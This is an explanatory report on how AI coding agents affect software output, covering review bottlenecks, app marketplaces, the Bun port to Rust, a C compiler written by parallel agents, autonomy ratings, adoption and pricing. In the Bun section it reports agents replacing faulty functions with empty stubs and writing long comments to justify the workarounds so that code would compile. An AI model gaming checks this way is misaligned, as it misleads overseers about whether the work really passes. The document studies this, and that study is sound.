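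Another weakness of the fit to autocomplete is that Docker's gains shrink in much the same way, and its effects on files, pull requests and releases were even larger. So part of the pattern may come from when people adopt new tools and how the researchers measured each stage. The finding that gains shrink is more reliable than the figure of 1.59.

### Help at later stages

A tool can partly overcome the limit by helping with the work that comes after coding. In the fitted model, a tool that raised pull requests by 30% would raise releases by 13%, which is more than an unlimited supply of code would raise them.

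Supervised agents seem to have done more than help write code. If they had only helped write lines of code, the formula would predict 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests, but the observed gains were 109% and 65%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes or pointing out what a reviewer needs to know. The larger gains may also be partly due to agent adopters' lower activity before adoption.

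Tool AI can help at a later stage, for example by marking a likely mistake in a pull request and leaving the decision to the reviewer. Under the formula, AI systems are therefore more useful when they help where people are the bottleneck, whether or not they are agents.

When an agent does take over a stage, a person still has to review its work. In the model, the useful output of such a stage is min(a, φh), the smaller of a and φh, where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the time a person spends reviewing it, and φ (phi) is the amount that person can review in an hour. Suppose agents open 20 pull requests a week for the online shop. If the programmer can review four an hour and has three hours, only 12 count as useful output. Doubling the agents' output would add nothing, but if the agents wrote clearer code that let her review six an hour, 18 would count.

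### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this bottleneck at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company did not limit the use of AI tools. Its developers first used Cursor and later mostly Claude Code.

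The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They based their main results on the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. These developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes each month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. About 12% came when developers started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. Practice may not explain all of this later growth, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code.

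The estimates also depend on the method. The average effect of adoption was 42% in the simplest analysis, but 14% and 18% in two analyses that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. Neither lower figure was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Better models could also explain some of the growth, as Demirer and colleagues concluded for Claude Code. When He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of practice, they could not. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

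Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, though a target for pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes rose faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the number of files per pull request did not rise, so the extra lines may partly reflect wordier code. He and colleagues had no data on releases, so they can't show how much more software the company shipped.

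Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers on large projects they knew well.

### Reviewers fall behind

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code.

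| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the company had 100 pull requests a month before, 11 got no human review, and at 310 a month, 99 would get none. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

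Review also became slower for changes that people examined closely. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were merged without written human comments.

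He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. These measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that works but is hard to change. If an agent fixed the shop's delivery bug by adding a needless condition, neither measure would detect it.

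AI reviewers that only comment are advisers, since a person still decides whether to merge the change. But late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically. Gwern's economic claim predicts this pressure on human review. Whether the company gained from skipping human review depends on how many mistakes a reviewer would have caught, which the study could not measure.

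### More apps but no more use

A release shows that a project published something, but not that anyone used it. Demirer and colleagues therefore also counted new apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, new Chrome browser extensions, and new projects on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

| Marketplace | New products a month before | New products a month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
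| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome extensions | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |

SourceForge showed no such rise. The increase in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before supervised agents reached the main products. Extensions are simpler than phone apps, so completion and chat may have been enough to increase their number.

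The researchers then totaled the use of each month's new products over their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. Between 2024 and 2025, total use was roughly stable for phone apps but fell for Chrome extensions, continuing an earlier decline. A growing share of new products had almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

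Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish something before anyone has tested and improved it enough to attract users. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but harder to find, since people's attention and the space in search results do not grow with the number of apps. The second explanation would apply even if AI did every stage of production perfectly. The researchers' data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

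They also argue that the additional apps did not give users a better choice, because if they had, more of them would have found at least a small audience. But the number of apps that find an audience can rise even when the share falls. If the number of new apps doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Each of the additional 2,800 may suit somebody better than what they used before.

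Supervised agents had been in the main products for barely a year, so the data allow little time for them to make a difference. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, and cover only new products, although many programmers improve existing ones. When the shop's programmer fixes the delivery bug, customers who spend exactly 50 euros benefit the same day, but the fix doesn't increase the number of new apps or their downloads.

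## Reports on large projects done by long-running agents

The studies of GitHub records report averages across thousands of developers. A few programmers have published detailed accounts of single projects that agents worked on for days or weeks. These accounts show what is possible, but not how often a similar attempt would succeed, because people seldom write up projects they abandoned. The two best-documented projects of 2026 were also led by experts at Anthropic, which makes the model they used.

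### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. If they forget to release memory, the program uses more and more of it, and if they release it twice or use it after releasing it, the program may crash. Bun had many such bugs. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

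*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. The work began on 3 May 2026, and Sumner merged the result 11 days later. He used about 50 Claude Code workflows, each of which divided a job among many agents, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work. At Anthropic's usual prices, the model's work before the merge would have cost about $165,000.

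Sumner made two main decisions himself. The first was to translate everything at once, because a gradual move would have needed a lot of temporary code. The second was to make the Rust code look as much like the Zig code as possible, so that his team would still understand it, and to leave improvements until later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A separate workflow went through the code's data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner read both documents before the translation started.

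He first tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that would have released the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted it.

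The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared a copy of the project and used commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands to the workflow. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He again corrected the process instead of the code, telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

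### How the tests guided the port

When the agents had translated all the files, none of the code worked. Sumner had divided the project into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster. Untangling the connections between these parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflow sorted by part and file and assigned to the agents. The agents then got Bun's basic commands to run, followed by its tests.

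Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the project's automatic test system first ran them, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and he checked that the tests were running.

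The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take a person about a year of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner read a good deal of the code alongside the original, but otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and following the guides. He could accept this level of review partly because the tests separately checked the result.

### What the tests missed

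By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig program performed a necessary step inside an assertion, which is a check that something is true. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished program, so everything worked in the version developers use for testing, but the finished program lacked the necessary step.

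Another fault came from unfinished work. An agent had temporarily set a limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048, and noted in a comment that the proper value would be set in a later phase. Nobody changed it, so Bun crashed on some large projects. The tests presumably did not include a project large enough to reach the limit.

About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees about memory do not fully apply. Some of these blocks will remain because Bun relies on libraries written in C and C++. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with generated input.

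The 11 days therefore run only to the merge, not to a finished release. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, Willison (2026) noted that version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, was still available only as an early test version. Anthropic had already been shipping it inside Claude Code for a month.

The port improved Bun. According to Sumner, version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and runs 2% to 5% faster in most of his tests. In a test that prepared the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of these gains came from work the team did after the translation.

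Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, or roughly 1,100 person-days, compared with 11 for one engineer. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI saved them, but their error was far smaller than this difference. Even if Sumner's estimate were ten times too high, the saving would still be large. However, the 11 days don't include the team's later work.

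He also says that the team would never have spent a year on the port. Without agents, they would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. So the benefit to Bun is the value of having the Rust version, rather than three years of engineers' wages.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project with less human direction. Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust, without internet access. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can execute, and this one had to be able to compile the Linux operating system.

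A short script started each agent on the project and replaced it with a new one when it finished. The agents chose their own tasks, with no agent in charge and no fixed order of work. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file so that the others would leave that task alone, and it later merged its changes with theirs.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He looked for good collections of compiler tests and wrote new tests when he noticed repeated mistakes. He kept the test output short, because thousands of lines would fill an agent's context window. Claude could not tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them.

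At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. Compiling Linux, however, was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the selected files, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

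After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler had 100,000 lines. It could build Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test collections. But it was not ready to replace GCC. Its own assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of building a program, were still faulty. Its programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. One part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs needs code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version exceeded 60, so the compiler passed that part to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but the agents' changes often broke something else.

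| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents started from | A working program in Zig | A description, tests and GCC for comparison |
| Main model | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at once | Up to about 64 | 16 |
| Time | 11 days to merge | Two weeks |
| Cost of the model | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Human work | One engineer watching on most days, then repairs by the team | One researcher, mostly designing tests and feedback |
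| State when reported | In use inside Claude Code, with 19 known faults fixed | Works on many projects but cannot replace GCC |

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Agents were available throughout, so much of the progress probably came from the models, although Carlini may also have improved the software around them.

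### Which parts needed an agent

With a chat assistant, Sumner would have had to copy each error message to the model and each correction back. The 16,000 compiler errors would have taken him 533 hours, or about 13 working weeks, at two minutes each. One correction often removes several errors, so the total might be much lower, but he would still have had the rest of the port to do.

A program could do the carrying without letting the model decide what to do next. Agentless, the fixed sequence of steps that did well on early benchmarks, works this way. The Bun port was closer to that method than the phrase "64 agents" suggests. Sumner decided the order of the stages and the role of each agent. He banned the agents from running the compiler during the translation. In the next stage, the workflow ran the compiler first and saved the errors, and the agents corrected the code without rerunning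 the compiler.

| Stage of the Bun port | What showed that something was wrong | Could a fixed sequence have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the files | Reviewing agents | Probably, if it supplied the relevant code |
| Fixing compiler errors | The compiler | Mostly, by repeating the same few steps |
| Fixing failing tests | The tests | The simple cases, but the cause of a failure can be anywhere in the program |
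| Correcting the workflows | Sumner, reading the output | No, this took his judgement |

These are judgements about the tasks, since nobody has repeated the port with a fixed sequence of steps. Letting the agent choose its own steps was probably most useful for failing tests. A crash in one file may come from a mistake in another, and an agent can trace the cause without knowing in advance which files it will need. A fixed sequence would fail unless it collected the right files beforehand.

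The compiler project relied more on agents choosing their own tasks, because they had no existing program to translate and had to discover most of the work as they went. Even so, a script could have assigned the failing tests. When the agents had to organise the work on Linux themselves, they all did the same job until Carlini gave them a better test. His method of swapping files was the kind of experiment Gwern expects agents to benefit from, but Carlini designed it rather than the agents.

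Both projects resemble Drexler's account of AI services, in which people state what they want and a system repeatedly produces and tests designs. They also support Gwern's economic claim. If Sumner had spent one minute approving each of the port's 6,502 non-merge commits, he would have needed 108 hours, or more than 13 eight-hour days, which is longer than the whole port took.

### How independent the companies say their agents are

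Anthropic and OpenAI have also rated how much everyday work their agents do without people. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share was below 1% in February.

The rating uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no person involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3 itself. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

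According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the rating on Slack messages and other internal records. Such records may show who did a task but not how good the result was or how long the task would have taken by hand. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

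The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also does not measure how much more capable Claude became, because a task counts only when it crosses from level 3 to level 4. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a large number of them across it.

The figure is also far below the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes, which had passed 80% by May. If an engineer decides each step of a task but lets Claude write all the code, the task would count as level 3.

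OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, used an AI classifier to examine the tasks that OpenAI's research staff had given to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

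OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering, especially on harder tasks. However, a researcher may intervene because the agent has gone wrong or just because she has changed her mind. The agents also improved during the six months the figure covers, so it may not apply to the newest ones.

It also leaves out the tasks that failed. If agents succeed at 60% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, and people intervene in 55% of those successes, the agents complete only 27% of all such tasks without help. That would still be a large change from the autocomplete of 2021, which could not complete any task of that length.

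By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. People therefore still made most of the decisions, even though agents carried out much of the work.

### What outsiders have checked

| Claim | Who reports it | Independent evidence |
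|---|---|---|
| Claude translated Bun in 11 days | Sumner, who works at Anthropic | Willison confirmed that Claude Code contains the Rust version |
| Agents wrote a working C compiler | Carlini, who works at Anthropic | The code is public, and an outside expert reviewed it |
| Claude leads 26% of research and development | Anthropic | None known for this figure |
| Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks had an intervention | OpenAI | None known |

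Willison searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, including parts of Bun. This confirms that Anthropic ships the port to its users, but not how much the port cost or how many hours Sumner spent on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so the port also advertised Anthropic's model.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the agents' compiler. In Willison's summary, Lattner was generally impressed. He thought AI was taking over rewrites and translation, making design and long-term care of the code more important. The review supports Carlini's account of what the agents built, but again not his cost figures.

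Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify some of its measurements. According to the website Globaia, METR examined the company from August to October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff, and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it would otherwise be. This separate estimate does not confirm the 26% figure.

### Jobs that suit long-running agents

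Both projects had a reliable way to check whether the agents' code was correct. Bun had the old program and its tests, and the compiler had GCC and test suites written by other people. The agents could also work on many parts at once, and their mistakes did no harm before anyone used the result. Neither project required the agents to find out what customers wanted.

These features are common in projects that move a program to another language or a newer version of a library, make a slow function faster, or write software for a file format with a published standard and many examples. Projects with few tests are less suitable, as are new products whose users have not yet decided what they need. Somebody can write tests first, as Carlini did, but for an old and poorly understood program, writing them may be most of the work.

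A translation can also carry over mistakes that the old program's tests never caught. The Bun port copied at least one from Zig, which was discovered when the wrongly set limit caused the program to run the faulty code. If agents translated the online shop into another language, they would copy the delivery bug into both the checkout and the invoices. The two totals would still match and every test would pass, even though the shop still charged for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros.

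## Convenience, prices and product decisions as reasons for the switch

Within about a year, agents had spread far beyond jobs like translating half a million lines of code, which few programmers will ever do. Larger gains may be one reason, but programmers may also have switched because agents are more pleasant to use, software companies earn more from them, or employers asked for them.

### What mere convenience would look like

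An agent is merely more convenient if it saves a programmer effort but she still finishes the same work in the same time. If convenience were the only advantage of agents, we should expect different evidence than if they also helped programmers get more done.

| Kind of evidence | If agents were only more convenient | If agents also got more done |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Rises when agents become easier to reach, and reacts little to better models | Rises when models improve |
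| Supervision | People approve fewer steps, but tasks and success rates stay the same | People hand over longer or harder tasks, and success rates hold up |
| Surveys | Users report less effort and the same results | Users report work they could not otherwise have finished |
| Prices | Users return to cheaper tools once they pay for each use | Users keep paying as their bills rise |
| Default settings | A new default moves users but not output | Output rises with use |
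| Employers | Cut spending once they have measured the results | Keep or raise it |

A better model makes an agent both more capable and less annoying to use, so a jump in adoption after a new release partly supports both capability and convenience as explanations. Programmers who never see the price because their employer pays also won't react to it.

### How quickly agents spread

For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues searched for traces of agents in 128,018 active GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. By 21 February 2026, 15,467 of them contained an agent's instruction or configuration file, or listed one for version control to ignore. Another 12,951 had no such file but had commits or pull requests that carried an agent's mark. Together, these two groups make up 22.2% of the projects.

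Some projects use agents without leaving either trace. Of the projects with agent files, 61% also had marked commits. If marked commits miss the same share of agent use in the remaining projects, the true number would be about 21,220 instead of 12,951, which would raise the total to 28.7%. By the end of May, the *Agentic Much?* estimate had risen to between 31.6% and 38.2%.

These are high rates for such new products, but a project can count as an adopter because one contributor tried an agent once. This may partly explain why busy projects adopt more often. Agent files appeared in 25% of the tenth of projects with the most pull requests and in 7% of the tenth with the fewest. Regular use was less common. Robbes and colleagues looked more closely at projects with agent files, marked commits and at least ten commits since adopting an agent. In 24% of these, agents helped with at least a fifth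 of the commits.

Autocomplete leaves no trace in GitHub projects, so they can't show how many people switched from it to agents. Cursor can count its users of both. *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026) reports that in March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its autocomplete, as users of its agent. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users.

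Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, adds that agent use grew more than fifteenfold in a year. If he is counting users, the number of Tab users would have roughly tripled, because the ratio of agent users to Tab users changed only fivefold. Many agent users may therefore have been new to Cursor, rather than people who had given up its autocomplete.

Truell credits better models for the switch. He says habits changed slowly through the summer of 2025 and then rapidly over the following months, as companies released models such as Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3. He was also promoting Cursor's new cloud agents, which had launched the day before.

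Demirer and colleagues counted how many developers adopted each agent in each week of 2025. Weekly adoption of Claude Code rose steeply around the release of Opus 4 in late May, which fits the view that better models drew people in. Weekly adoption of Codex jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave the agent internet access, and then stayed roughly level through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This pattern fits that view less well, since internet access is a product decision, though it also lets an agent do more, such as look up documentation.

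### Did agents replace advice?

Surveys cover people whose activity doesn't show up on GitHub. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work in late April 2026, compared with 31% in its 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

A chart in the 2026 article suggests that most new agent users came from other AI tools. It shows the share of people who used AI but not agents falling from 37% in 2025 to 16% in 2026. But the 37% seems to come from confusing two survey answers. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 13.8% of the 2025 respondents used AI only as a copilot or for autocomplete, while 37.9% did not plan to use agents.

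The total share of respondents using AI is a safer guide. In the main survey, Stack Overflow (2025) found that 78.5% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally. In April 2026, 75% used either agents or other AI tools. The total hardly changed, but the share of AI users who used agents rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. This suggests that agents spread mainly among people who already used AI, as one would expect if agents were replacing advice.

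The 2025 question had more than 33,000 answers, but the comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their questions differently. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see its surveys, so the respondents are not a random sample of programmers.

*The Hype Meets the Data* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports a similar change in another survey, of 7,258 web developers. On average, they estimated that AI wrote 28% of their code in 2025 and 56% in 2026, though these figures don't separate agents from other tools.

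None of these surveys shows whether people chose agents for their results or their convenience. Some developers in METR's trials refused to work without AI, but they too might have done so for either reason.

### How closely people supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Most turns were therefore short steps, taken while a programmer watched who could probably have done the same work by following a chat assistant's advice. Convenience could explain much of this use.

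The longest turns are harder to explain that way. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that it didn't jump when new models came out, and suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. It concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people allowed them. However, turn length is an ambiguous measure, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

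Experienced users also approved fewer steps. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so these users had changed the setting themselves. Anthropic has since made a less supervised mode the default, so later records will partly reflect that decision.

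The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, they had received enough help to continue without it, which is how people use an adviser.

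Part of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who stays. A programmer who distrusts agents is unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic's staff give the clearest example of the pattern in the right-hand column. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude classified the sessions, and its users in this case work for the company that makes it.

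Elsewhere, full autonomy was still unusual. Stack Overflow found that 63% of its respondents rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously. According to Demirer and colleagues, few developers use only an autonomous agent, which fits the fivefold rise in supervised use among those who adopt one. If handing over whole tasks were simply a better way to work, we might expect supervised use to fall once developers start doing it. Developers may need both kinds of use because some tasks are too vague to hand over. But developers who are growing more enthusiastic about agents in general would also use both kinds more, so the fivefold rise does not show that using one kind leads to using the other.

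Even agents that run on their own in the cloud often get repeated human help. In June 2026, Cursor found that its cloud agents opened a pull request in about a third of conversations where the user wrote only once, and in more than four fifths of those with 12 or more turns. People merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. About 22% of short conversations therefore ended in a merged change, compared with at least 47% of long ones. Some of the short conversations were probably questions or abandoned experiments, but much of what these agents delivered still came after the user had returned several times.

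Running several agents at once offers more than convenience. A programmer can have them work in parallel as long as she can review what they produce, whereas she couldn't carry out several advisers' suggestions at the same time. This gain seems to have reached a minority so far. In the most engaged group of Cursor users, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

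### Karpathy's change of practice

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, publicly described his switch to agents. In October 2025, he said of agents that "they just don't work", as The Decoder reported. *LLM Coding Notes* (Karpathy, 2026), a summary of his post of 26 January, says that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete, and 20% with agents. In December, he did 80% with agents and the rest was edits and touch-ups.

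According to ShiftMag's *Andrej Karpathy Admits Software Development Has Changed for Good*, Karpathy called the switch to agents the biggest change to his way of coding in two decades. He also admitted that telling a model in words what to write "hurts the ego a bit". In February, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he said that agents had barely worked before December but had since become reliable, because the models were better and could stay on a task for longer. He gave the example of a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, which he thought would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

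The timing of Karpathy's switch is useful evidence that convenience alone doesn't explain it. Agents had been in the main products since early 2025, so he could have had their convenience for most of that year. He changed his habits only in the weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, even though doing so hurt his pride somewhat. Demirer and colleagues saw Claude Code's effect on commits rise in the same weeks.

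He is only one programmer, though, and an unusually skilled one who can choose his own projects. His estimate of a weekend is the kind of guess that the developers in METR's study got wrong. He compared agents with writing code by hand and with autocomplete, but he didn't say how far he would have got by asking the December model for advice.

### What agents cost to run

An agent uses far more computation than autocomplete, which gives its seller both a cost and something to charge for. To complete a line, the tool sends the surrounding code to the model once. An agent sends the whole, growing conversation again at every step. If the prompt starts at c tokens and grows by d tokens per step, then n steps process

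n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 1,200 tokens per step processes about 9.8 million tokens over 120 steps. Half as many steps would take only 2.7 million, so token use grows faster than the number of steps. The example is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues measured 15.6 million tokens per solved task for one model in the OpenHands loop. If the online shop's programmer sees 200 autocomplete suggestions while she writes a feature, and each takes 2,000 tokens, the total is 400,000, or about one twenty-fourth of the agent's. The difference in cost is again smaller than the difference in tokens.

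On Cursor's own benchmark, the average cost of a task ranges from $0.31 to $10.51, depending on the model. Copilot cost $10 a month in 2022, less than the average cost of one task with the most expensive model.

Use is also very uneven. Over four weeks in 2026, a tenth of Cursor's users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens, roughly 17 times as many per person as the rest. Citing the company's data, Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor, while the user at the 90th percentile generates close to 9,000.

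Flat subscriptions and usage-based pricing give programmers and sellers different incentives. With a flat subscription, one more task costs the programmer nothing, so she may run an agent even when the result is of little value. The seller pays for the extra use and has a reason to ration agents or sell a larger plan. Under usage-based pricing, the seller earns money from every extra step, and the programmer has a reason to consider whether a cheaper tool would do.

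Sellers have moved towards charging for usage. Stack Overflow notes that in spring 2026, GitHub announced usage charges on top of the Copilot subscription, and Anthropic changed its policy for subscribers who ran up high costs with agents such as OpenClaw. Subscriptions have also become more expensive. A 2026 survey of software engineers by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer found that companies commonly pay around $100 to $200 a month per engineer for the larger plans of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

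Higher prices have not visibly put people off. The share of respondents who saw cost as a barrier to using agents fell from 53% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 38% in April 2026. But the programmers who decide whether to start an agent often don't pay for it. In The Pragmatic Engineer's survey, more engineers said their employer paid for their tools than said they paid themselves. The April survey also came too early to show how people responded to the new usage charges.

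### Default settings

Changes of default can separate what users wanted from what sellers wanted, because users who dislike a new default can switch back. Cursor made its agent the default in February 2025, and in March it still had 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users. The new default was evidently not enough to move most users to the agent, although they could also have used Tab while writing code and the agent for other jobs.

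By contrast, when Cursor rebuilt its product around agents, many of its users had already switched to them. InfoQ (2026) describes Cursor 3, released in April 2026, as a response to developers spending more time directing agents than editing code. Agent users already outnumbered Tab users two to one, so Cursor was following its customers at least as much as leading them.

After the default first changed, the companies in Sarkar's study merged 39% more pull requests, though newer models may account for some of that. If the new default had moved people to a tool that was merely easier to use, the number of merged pull requests should have stayed about the same.

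Autocomplete probably sold many of Cursor's subscriptions in the same period. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports in *Cursor Hits $200M ARR with Agents* that Cursor's annual recurring revenue, its subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, doubled from $100 million at the end of 2024 to $200 million in March 2025. Sacra attributes this growth to the move to agents, but Tab users still outnumbered agent users by 2.5 to 1 that month. The agent may nevertheless have attracted new subscribers or persuaded existing ones to pay for a larger plan.

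### Employers

Employers can also push programmers towards agents. At a company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues, the chief technology officer wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Agents open pull requests easily, so a target like that favours them whether or not customers get better software.

Half of the senior executives in Stack Overflow's survey used agents daily themselves, compared with 40% of full-stack developers and 28% of academic researchers. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers use them less partly because they don't have the usual workplace productivity goals. Researchers may also write less code or worry more about errors. Three quarters of the executives disagreed that cost was a barrier.

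Pressure from managers can't fully explain the switch. Many open-source contributors have no manager, yet Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in more than a fifth of the projects they examined. Encouragement also has limits, since adoption of Copilot at Accenture levelled off at around 60%.

Some employers have begun to question their AI spending. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its AI budget in four months, and that companies across the industry are asking engineers to justify the spending. Jellyfish's *The State of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026, for the first time, a single user spent more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns.

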